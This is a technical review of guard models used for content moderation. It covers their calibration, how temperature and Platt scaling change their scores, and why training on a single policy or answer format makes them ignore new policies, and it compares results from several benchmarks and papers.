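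A fast encoder can pass difficult cases to a larger model. Minko and colleagues tried this with one of the compact versions on a multilingual test. When the encoder passed on every prompt it classified with confidence below 0.95, 43% of prompts went to an 8-billion-parameter model and F1 rose from 66.2 to 77.4. With a threshold of 0.99, 62% went to the larger model and F1 reached 81.1. The larger model alone scored 85.8, so the encoder was still making enough mistakes with more than 99% confidence to lower the score.

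### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of such overconfidence is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Confidence here is the probability of the label the model chose, so with two labels it is never below 0.5. Take ten predictions:

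| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 | 0.96 | 4 (0.80) | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3 | 0.85 | 2 (0.67) | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 2 | 0.65 | 1 (0.50) | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.165. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, because a model that flips a coin and reports 50% confidence has an ECE near zero on a balanced test set.

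Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, made the first broad measurement of calibration in guard models, testing nine models on twelve benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on users' prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on chatbots' replies. The researchers consider anything over 10% poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. For several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, most predictions had a confidence above 90%.

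On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Most of that error, at least 21 points, must come from correct verdicts that had too little confidence. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13% when F1 is that high.

Liu and colleagues also replaced chatbots' replies with a blank space and had Llama Guard models classify the result. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% chance of being safe when the prompt was harmless, but only 16% when the prompt was harmful. The model was partly classifying the prompt instead of the reply, a shortcut that works when harmful prompts usually get harmful replies.

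*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and found expected calibration errors from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 20.5% for six prompted general-purpose models. So fine-tuning for moderation doesn't necessarily make calibration worse than prompting does, although two of the guard models had trained on data related to the tests, and the general-purpose models were fairly old and small.

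The lowest calibration errors come from models that don't write a label. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, added a classification head to a 2-billion-parameter model for text and images and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a model to predict the words of a post given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe". The model then chooses the label under which the post is more likely. This spreads the training signal over the whole text instead of one word. Its average ECE was 8.8%, against 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, but the two models also differ in base model and training data.

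### Why training pushes scores to the extremes

A hard label sets the target probability at exactly 1 or 0. Softmax never quite reaches either, so training can always reduce the loss on an example by widening the gap between the logits, even when the model already classifies it correctly. For example, if the logit for the correct label is 2 higher than for the other one, the probability of the correct label is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling the gap to 4 raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02.

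Conflicting labels on identical posts should limit how large the logits grow, because the loss is then lowest at a score between 0 and 1. But real posts are rarely identical, and a model with billions of parameters can memorise each post's label. Nothing in the training data then limits the logits, and the model also produces large logits for new posts that it misclassifies. This is consistent with Khan and Misri's finding that many more passes over the same examples widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

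### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T, much as ShieldGemma's formula does. A team chooses T after training to minimise cross-entropy on separate labelled data. Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 for the six general-purpose models and cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ECE of Na's guard model fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Temperature scaling keeps all posts in the same order, so it doesn't change which ones the model considers most suspicious. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after a temperature of 9.0 reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 36.8% to 11.8%. Temperature scaling also doesn't help a team that sets its threshold by precision, because recall at 90% precision (R@P90) depends only on the order. It is useful when someone needs to read a score as a probability,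 for example to compare two models or estimate how many violations a batch contains.

Choosing which posts to send to human reviewers also depends on how the confidence scores rank them. Leaving out the half of cases where Na's model was least confident reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The same rule reduced the error rate of OLMo 2, one of Hu's general-purpose models, only from 32.2% to 24.7%, although OLMo 2 had one of the lowest ECEs among the six.

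The temperature also has to suit the data. Liu and colleagues first fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. That barely helped with prompts, and for the guard model MD-Judge it raised the average ECE on replies from 11.4% to 14.5%. Just 100 examples from the right source worked better:

| ECE on WildGuardMix prompts | Original | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
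|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Even then, all three remained poorly calibrated. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a Turkish decision model, reports a similar failure on support questions from outside the training data, where applying a temperature raised a version of ECE from 0.027 to 0.045.

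Changes to training can also improve calibration. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training guard models to be robust to changes in wording calibrated them about as well as temperature scaling did, without losing accuracy.

A single temperature can't correct a model that leans towards one label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents Platt scaling as a more flexible alternative. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one constant and then adds a second. The second constant can undo the effect of class weights. For example, a weight of 70 raises the logit by log 70, or about 4.2, which Platt scaling can subtract.

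Moderation teams need this shift even without class weights, because most benchmarks contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic. Take a model that is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful. A score of 0.82 means the odds are 4.6 to 1 that the item is harmful. If only 2% of the platform's posts are harmful but the posts otherwise resemble the test items, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, and a post with that score has an 8.5% chance of being a violation. To correct the scores, the team has to know how common violations are on its platform.

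## Overfitting to one policy and one kind of instruction

Rescaling a classifier's scores after training doesn't help if the model applies the wrong rules. Editing the policy in the prompt changes the rules the model applies only if it uses that text, and training on a single policy doesn't reward the model for using it.

### Why a model may ignore its policy

Suppose a platform fine-tunes a model on four posts, always with policy A in the prompt. Policy A bans threats, slurs and gambling adverts. Policy B is the same except that it allows gambling adverts.

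| Post | Under policy A | Under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | No violation | No violation |
| A threat against a neighbour | Violation | Violation |
| A slur aimed at a stranger | Violation | Violation |
| An advert for a betting site | Violation | No violation |

A model could label all four posts correctly by checking each one against the policy, or by ignoring the policy and learning that threats, slurs and betting adverts are violations. Both approaches can reach the same loss. If the platform then switches to policy B, the model that checks the policy allows the betting advert, while the one that ignores it still flags the advert. The second model still gets the other three posts right, so a test set on which the two policies mostly agree would barely show the problem.

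If every training prompt contains policy A, the training loss doesn't depend on how the model would answer under policy B.

Now suppose the platform trains on each post twice, once with each policy, so the betting advert has opposite labels in its two examples. A model that ignores the policy does best by giving the advert a score of 0.5 both times. Its loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 on each of the two examples, which adds 0.17 to the average over all eight. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero, which is why later guard models are trained on varied policies.

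Training on one policy doesn't reward a model for reading it, but that doesn't mean the training destroys any ability to read policies that the base model already had. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested what happens to that ability, using games instead of moderation.

Researchers fine-tuned two language models on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every prompt listed the same four commands (up, down, left and right). One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, then solved 98% of similar puzzles. The model solved none when the prompt renamed the commands, for example using "1" for up.

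The researchers then used the renamed commands in the prompt but accepted only the old ones as moves. The model solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Early in training, the models mostly used the commands in the prompt, but they stopped as training continued. When Lin and colleagues instead trained Qwen on random command words and explained their meanings in each prompt, it solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with renamed commands.

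The loss isn't always total, though. In a card game where the prompt sets the values of the face cards, Qwen fell from 61% to about 24% when those values changed, while the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 71% to zero.

### One policy at a time on SafeEditBench

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on moderation in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a copy in which an image-editing model has changed only the part that makes it unsafe, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The overall scene is the same in both, so a classifier can't use it to tell them apart.

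Human annotators labelled the images under five policies written by Google's Gemini. L1, the most permissive, allows all speech except things like threats, targeted harassment and fraud, and none of the images violates it. L3 resembles the rules of an ordinary platform. L5, which could belong to a theocracy, bans nude statues, gambling adverts and any image of a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

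The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They used either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The scores are F1, except under L1, where they are accuracy because there are no violations to find.

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
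| Base model | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SFT on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| SFT on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| RL on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| SFT on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that current guard models cannot generalise from one policy to another. The zeros in the second row are weak evidence for this, because every label under L1 is "safe". A model can minimise its loss by always answering "safe", without using either the policy or the image, and it then has an F1 of 0 wherever there are violations. Training on many policies would have taught it the same answer if all the labels had been "safe". Llama Guard, which had no training on L1, produced nearly the same row, with 100 under L1, 42.4 under L4 and 0 under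 the other three.

The other SFT rows show much smaller changes. After SFT on L5, accuracy fell from 47.5 to 40.7 under L1 and from 20.6 to 19.2 under L2, though the paper calls these "severe accuracy drops". The L1 scores are all multiples of 1/118, so the team probably scored 118 images, which would make the L1 drop a difference of eight images. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The model trained on L5 also did slightly better than the base model under L3 and L4.

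SFT on L4 provides better evidence of overfitting. It lowered F1 under the stricter L5 by 12 points, as one would expect if the model kept applying L4. But it raised accuracy under L1 by 15 points, which suggests that the model also became less likely to flag images in general.

The base model seems to have made little use of the policy text even before fine-tuning, which is a bigger problem for the claim that training on one policy destroys policy-following. It flagged 62 of the 118 images under L1, although none of them violates that policy. Under L5, its F1 was 70.3, while flagging every image would give about 74.

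The RL models may have stayed close to the base model because they learned less, so the results also don't show that RL protects the ability to follow other policies. RL on L1, where the correct answer is always "safe", left most scores almost unchanged, but the model also classified only three more images correctly under L1. On L5, RL gained 2.5 points, while SFT gained 14. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SFT and RL models that had learned the training policy equally well.

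### What QwenGuard lost

Piao and colleagues also tested QwenGuard-7B, a guard model for images that other researchers had trained with SFT. Its training data comes from *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which built 4,571 training examples around a taxonomy of nine harm categories. The model answers in JSON with a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written reason.

For comparison, Piao and colleagues used the same data to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL, rewarding it for correct verdicts. In the table, UnsafeBench is an image safety test made by another team, and general ability is the average score on four tests unrelated to safety.

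| | Base model | QwenGuard (SFT) | RL on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| SafeEditBench | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General ability | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard gained 27 points on the test that matches its training data, but only two on UnsafeBench, and it lost 16 on SafeEditBench. It also lost 21 points of general ability. The worst result was on BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, where the score fell from 54.7 to 12.1. Random guessing would score higher, so QwenGuard was probably failing to choose an option.

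In one of the paper's examples, the researchers gave QwenGuard a photo of a street and asked how many cars were approaching. The options were 0, 1 and 2, and they asked for only the letter of the answer. QwenGuard returned a safety assessment that described the street and said the image didn't violate any of the policy categories provided. The RL model answered with the correct letter.

The constant-policy argument doesn't fully explain these losses, because about 41% of the full LlavaGuard dataset uses a modified policy. In some of these examples, Helff and colleagues took an unsafe image, changed the policy to allow the category it violated, and relabeled the image "safe". A model that ignored the policy would get these examples wrong. Helff and colleagues' own model trained on this data, LlavaGuard-7B, handled about 89% of such exceptions correctly, as calculated from its reported accuracy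 and combined score.

But the policy varied only within one taxonomy. The modified prompts contain a statement that a certain category is "declared as non-violating". A model could learn to look for that statement and ignore most of the rest of the policy. This shortcut would work on LlavaGuard's own test and fail on L5, which has a different structure and covers heresy and moneylending. It would explain QwenGuard's results on both benchmarks, although neither paper tests for it.

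RL on the same data avoided the general loss and did far better than QwenGuard on UnsafeBench. But on SafeEditBench it scored three points below the base model, which had no safety training. When Piao and colleagues added edited image pairs to the RL training data, the score rose to 49.4. This beat other guard models at following unfamiliar policies but was less than a point above the base model. They recommend a two-stage method that begins with SFT on image captions, but the SafeEditBench results don't include the model trained with both stages.

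That first stage shows that SFT doesn't necessarily cause a large loss of general ability. The team fine-tuned the base model on about 100,000 unsafe images with captions that described the harmful content. The base model wrote the initial captions, and a more permissive model added the details it had left out. General ability fell by only 3.5 points, although this stage used more than twenty times as many examples as QwenGuard's training. The answers in the caption data stayed close to the base model's usual style, while QwenGuard's were all safety assessments in the same format. The two models also had different training settings, which may account for part of the gap in forgetting.

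### Format specialisation

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) had already described this kind of loss in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They call it format specialisation, meaning that the model uses the answer format of its training task for everything else.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate from English to German.

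The model learned this format before it learned the task. To show this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data. The answers were still all "True" or "False" but no longer depended on the sentences, so the model could learn only the format from them. They compared the gradients on the real and shuffled data, which give the direction in which training changes the weights. At the first step, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2, and almost all of the trivia answers were "True" or "False".

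The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 17.6% to 0.2%, and its scores on two translation and two summarisation tasks fell to zero. On a similar task with the same kind of answer, accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. This suggests that the model kept much of its knowledge but no longer produced it in the right form.

The researchers' remedy supports that reading. They trained in two stages:

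1. They froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a short list of learned vectors placed before the input. Because the format is the first thing that training picks up, most of it ended up in the soft prompt.
2. They froze the soft prompt and fine-tuned the model with the prompt still attached.

With the soft prompt removed for other tasks, the model answered 17.6% of the trivia questions correctly, the same as before fine-tuning. It scored 92.8% on the training task, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the soft prompt and the model together, instead of one after the other, reduced accuracy on the trivia questions to below 1%.

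QwenGuard's answer to the question about cars fits this account well. But mT5 had no earlier training in following instructions, and Wang and colleagues changed all its weights, so their result may overstate the risk for newer models and for methods that train fewer weights. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 42,000 conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and answer with a single token. The model scored 0.854 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before training and 0.856 after. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 0.595 to 0.596.

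LoRA may have limited the damage. The training prompts may have helped too, because they asked for only a "1" or a "0", so giving short answers was consistent with following instructions. Martin and Roger didn't test which of these was responsible.

The same kind of training still caused two narrower failures, which Martin and Roger call sticking and overflowing. In sticking, a model trained to detect harmful requests kept answering "yes" to similar harmful conversations when the question changed to "Is the user French?" It had answered that question correctly before training. In overflowing, a model trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems.

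The constant-policy argument predicts these failures. The question was the same throughout training, so a model could learn to answer it without reading it. If all the harmful conversations in the training data concern cyberattacks, a model can also answer "yes" to any harmful conversation and still get every training label right.

General benchmarks can miss sticking because their questions look nothing like the training data. In Martin and Roger's experiments, sticking appeared when the new question came with content similar to the model's training data. A deployed guard model classifies such content all the time, so a platform that changes its policy could encounter sticking even if the model does well on IFEval.

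### Testing one image under different policies

A more direct test is to keep the content the same, change the policy and see whether the verdict changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy pairs. The policies cover seven kinds of risk in settings such as family products, medical education and journalism. A medical policy might allow a photo of a naked patient that a family policy blocks.

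The benchmark's policy shift score (PSS) uses pairs of prompts with the same image but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly, so always giving the same answer scores 0 and flipping a coin scores 25 on average. A model can get a respectable F1 even if it ignores the policy. About half the labels in the benchmark are "unsafe", so flagging everything gives an F1 of around 67.

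| | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base model | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Piao and colleagues' RL model | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter base model rarely gave the right answer under both policies, and QwenGuard did slightly better. So training on LlavaGuard's taxonomy didn't remove the ability to adapt to these policies, because the base model hardly had it. The base model's results on SafeEditBench agree with this. Larger general models did much better, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer the best available.

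PolicyShiftGuard-7B starts from the same Qwen base model. Song and colleagues first used SFT on 3,000 examples with varied policies, shuffling the order and names of the policies in each prompt so that the model couldn't rely on their positions. They then trained on matched prompts in which the same image violates one policy and complies with another. These are contrastive pairs in which the policy changes and the content stays the same. Besides the ordinary loss, this stage uses a loss on each pair:

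pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", and m is a fixed margin. Suppose m is 1 and the model gives the image a score of 3 under both policies. The pair loss is 1, as it would be if both scores were −3. The model can only reduce the loss by scoring the image higher under the policy that blocks it than under the other policy, which requires using the policy text. If the scores are 3 under the blocking policy and 1 under the other, the difference exceeds the margin and the loss is zero.

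Much of the improvement came from training on varied policies. On policies absent from the training data, the base model had a PSS of 0, and ordinary SFT without shuffling raised it to 67.2. Shuffling raised average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered PSS on the unseen policies to 57.5. The second stage raised PSS on those policies to 70.4 but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on policies of the kind used in the first stage.

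The matched prompts didn't help without the pair loss. When Song and colleagues removed that loss, average F1 fell to 59.2, below the 72.9 the model had reached before the second stage. Training on both versions of an image as separate examples was apparently not enough.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, 13 points above the base model and 16 above Piao and colleagues' RL model. It was trained on labelled examples without RL, so Piao and colleagues' results with SFT on one policy or one taxonomy don't show that SFT in general makes a model inflexible.

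The comparison on Song and colleagues' benchmark favours their model, because it was trained on prompts with the same structure and the others weren't. The team computed the benchmark's labels by applying fixed rules to image descriptions produced by three AI models. People who judged the images without seeing these labels matched them 88% to 90% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. The published tests cover only image safety, so they don't show whether PolicyShiftGuard kept the general abilities that QwenGuard lost.

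## What a greater variety of instructions adds

PolicyShiftGuard learned to follow unfamiliar policies after training on varied ones, but that experiment doesn't show how much variety a model needs. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) measured this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, using an artificial task where they could control the number of instructions exactly.

The models rewrite strings of letters. Each prompt contains a rule, which serves as the instruction, and a string to apply it to. The rule iss → art means replacing the first "iss" with "art", so "mississippi" becomes "martissippi". Under the rule ss → t, the same word becomes "mitissippi", so a model can't get the answer from the string alone.

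The researchers trained small six-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch. Every training set had a million examples, but the number of rules varied. With 100 rules, each rule applied to 10,000 strings, and with 100,000 rules, each applied to only ten. The test set had 100,000 examples with rules that never appeared in training.

Models trained on fewer than 300 find-and-replace rules never learned to apply new ones. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more applied new rules reliably, even with only a handful of examples of each. Plausibly, a model can memorise what a few hundred rules do, but with thousands it is easier to learn the general operation. Zhang and colleagues say they have no theory for the effect.

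In a second version of the task, which is closer to moderation, some strings don't contain the letters that the rule replaces, and the model should return them unchanged. It has to check whether the rule applies, much as a guard model has to check whether a post falls under a policy. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged when given a new rule. A classifier that passes every post under an unfamiliar policy would make the same mistake. Copying is easy to learn because it is the most common single operation. In a set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules, if 10% of the strings need no change, copying is correct 10,000 times and any one rule applies only 900 times.

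Training on varied strings also helps, although Zhang and colleagues call the number of rules the key factor. In one of their tests, the letters to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. With 1,000 rules, a model trained only on strings with one occurrence was right 41% of the time, compared with 94% for a model trained on strings with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences. With 500 rules, the figures were 0% and 62%, so varied strings made up for much of the shortage of rules.

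### Many rules of the same kind

A large number of rules didn't help if they were all alike. In some experiments, the researchers trained models only on rules with a certain pattern, such as letters repeated three or more times ("aaabbbccc"). These models could apply new rules with the same number of repeats, but their accuracy was zero on rules with fewer repeats or none. The same happened with rules built from repeated groups of letters ("abcabcabc") and from mirrored groups ("abccbaabc").

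Mixing the first two patterns made no difference. When the researchers mixed all three, the models still failed to apply less restricted rules after training on 500 rules, but reached high accuracy after training on 5,000. The researchers don't explain why a third pattern helped when a second didn't.

They also made some rules much more common than others, as they are in real training sets. This hurt models trained on 1,000 rules but had little effect with 10,000 or more. They explain that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples has little effect on the model. This explanation is incomplete, because models trained on an even split among 100,000 rules do well even though each rule gets only 0.001% of the examples. Perhaps a few dominant rules encourage memorisation even when many rare ones are present.

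These models had no pretrained knowledge, which the researchers list as a limitation. A pretrained language model can already replace one word with another, so they gave Llama 2 the harder task of replacing a word and then encrypting the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "dog" becomes "eph". After fine-tuning on few instructions, Llama 2 solved only the cases that needed no change, and it improved as the number of instructions grew. The general pattern therefore seems to hold for pretrained models, but the threshold of 400 rules can't be used to estimate how many policies a guard model needs.

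### Specialist models trained partly on other tasks

In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the same researchers moved to real fine-tuning data. They trained two code-writing models of about 7 billion parameters on 20,000 examples each, replacing some of the programming tasks with general requests from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. The scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over two programming tests and a stricter version of each.

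| Programming + general examples | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 + 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 + 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 + 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 + 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 15,000 + 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 10% general data, and the benefit shrank as that share grew. The gains were small, though. DeepSeek-Coder's came almost entirely from HumanEval, where it solved ten more of the 164 problems. Its score on the other test, MBPP, fell from 75.7 to 75.4.

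*ONLY-IF* (2024), a later version of this work, reports that DeepSeek-Coder's best mixture of 20,000 examples beat the 66.4 scored by a model trained on 75,000 programming examples. However, the larger runs trained all the weights and the smaller ones used LoRA, so the data wasn't the only difference. Among the larger runs, which are fairer to compare, replacing 2,500 of the 75,000 examples with an equal mix of general requests and reasoning problems raised the score to 68.4, while replacing 15,000 lowered it to 65.9.

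*ONLY-IF* also covers general-purpose models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on maths, coding and logic problems, with or without broader instructions from a dataset called OpenOrca:

| Training data | Following instructions (IFEval) | Average of other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 problems | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 80,000 problems | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 10,000 problems + 10,000 from OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |

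They conclude that variety matters more than quantity, but this held only on IFEval, where four times as much of the same data didn't help. On the other tests, the larger set did better than the varied one. Following instructions, which IFEval tests, is the more relevant ability for a guard model whose policy is likely to change. Martin and Roger's experiments support this, since training on general instructions largely stopped their models from answering an old question when the prompt contained a new one.

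### STAND-Guard and cross-task fine-tuning

In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to moderation at Microsoft. They trained one model on many moderation tasks and tested it on tasks it had never seen. They call this method cross-task fine-tuning. Each prompt contains a guideline that defines the unwanted content and sets the format of the answer. If a public dataset came without definitions, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write them.

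The base model was Mistral 7B, and the training data was about 175,000 examples from 20 yes/no tasks in English. Fourteen tasks came from BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot answers labelled for harms such as animal abuse, privacy violations and terrorism. Another was to judge whether an answer was unsafe in general. The other five used the company's private data on hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and jailbreaks.

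The main test covered 38 English yes/no tasks from other datasets, including sexism, irony and threats. The researchers also tested the model on other languages and on tasks with more than two possible labels. The scores are average F1:

| | English, yes/no | Other languages | Multiple labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model | 0.400 | 0.274 | 0.423 |
| STAND-Guard | 0.577 | 0.414 | 0.519 |
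| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.588 | 0.591 | 0.684 |

On the English yes/no tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored within about one point of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. On tasks that differed more from its training data, it scored well below both GPT models but still above its base model.

F1 rose on 29 of the 38 English tasks and fell on seven. Some of the gain probably has little to do with understanding new guidelines. The researchers counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, and only STAND-Guard had been trained on the format. STAND-Guard also learned how often to flag, since only about 10% of its training labels were positive. F1 rose from the base model's 0.084 to 0.512 on a set of comments where 6% are obscene, but fell from 0.609 to 0.179 on another set where half are. A model that had only learned to flag less often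 would show both changes.

#### Adding more tasks

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of STAND-Guard without the private data. It averaged 0.72 on the four private tasks in the test, compared with 0.42 for the base model and 0.81 for the full STAND-Guard, so public data alone produced more than three quarters of the improvement. This is encouraging for a company with few labels of its own, but the test is easier than it appears because the private tasks cover hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, which all have close counterparts in the public data.

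Adding the private tasks also raised the average on the 15 public tasks from 0.615 to 0.646. The private tasks added 25,000 examples, so the gain may come from more data rather than more tasks. The researchers didn't report how the reduced versions did on the 38 left-out tasks, so the study has no equivalent of the curve for string rules, which held the number of examples fixed.

A larger base model helped mainly with unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues gave the same training to Mixtral, a model several times the size of Mistral 7B. It scored about the same as STAND-Guard on the training tasks (0.671 against 0.680) but higher on the left-out tasks combined (0.577 against 0.533).

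The worst result for the claim that STAND-Guard adapts to new policies is on Reddit, where communities set their own rules. Fine-tuning lowered the base model's F1 on these rules from 0.159 to 0.126. About half of the posts in the test broke a rule, so STAND-Guard must have caught only around 7% of the violations. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.467, which is still below the 0.67 that flagging every post would score.

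### Rewordings, new categories and new policies

STAND-Guard's training varied the category of harm much more than the rules within a category, which may explain this failure. Researchers use "diversity" for several changes to the prompt that teach different things. Suppose a player writes "You played like an idiot" in a game's chat:

| Change | Instruction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does the post insult someone? | Yes |
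| New wording | Is anyone being insulted in this post? | Yes |
| New category | Does the post threaten someone? | No |
| New policy | Does the post insult someone? Insults about how a player performed are allowed. | No |

New wordings teach a model to give the same answer however a developer phrases the question, but they can't teach it to use the question, because the label doesn't change with the wording. A model that ignores the instruction can still get every example right, as it could if the policy were constant. Shuffling the order and names of the policies, as Song and colleagues did for PolicyShiftGuard, has much the same limit, because it doesn't make the model compare two versions of a rule.

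**New categories** penalise a model that ignores the instruction, as long as similar posts appear under several of them. *Shieldstral*'s yes/no format allows this because the developer states the criterion in the question, so the same post can need different answers to different questions. If all the hate speech examples are tweets and all the self-harm examples are forum posts, the model can infer the task from the content alone. Even with well-mixed data, it may need only the category's name. A model that relies on the meaning it has already learned for "insult" will get the first three rows of the table right and the last one wrong.

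**New policies** that change the correct label make the model read the definition and its exceptions. Chakrabarti and colleagues build their training data around policies that contradict one another on similar content. In the string-rewriting experiments, each new rule also changes the correct answer for the same string, so the results support training on many different policies. They don't suggest that a thousand paraphrases of one policy would have the same effect.

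Policies can also be too alike, as the rules with repeated letters were. PolicyShiftGuard's 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 86.8 on policies from the family it was trained on and 67.0 on policies it had never seen. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the scores were 85.6 and 47.8. The smaller model learned the training policies almost as well but did much worse on new ones, similar to the pattern for STAND-Guard and Mixtral.

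### Guard models trained on many policies

Several later studies train guard models on varied policies. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes models trained on a large set of generated policies and tested on rules absent from training. The 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B, scored a combined F1 of 33.9 across these rules and a standard safety test. Training on the generated policies raised this score, and training the model to reason raised it further.

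A higher score doesn't prove that the model checks each rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule in the prompt and deleted only that rule, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, which has no guard training, and 82% for Qwen3-4B when it reasons before answering.

Li and colleagues conclude that training as a guard model weakened the ability to reason about policies. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because it compares DynaGuard-8B with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rather than with its own base model. Qwen3-4B also missed many violations when given the full policy, with an F1 of 26.9 against DynaGuard-8B's 56.6. A tendency to answer "safe" would help it on the modified prompts, because "safe" is the correct answer to all of them.

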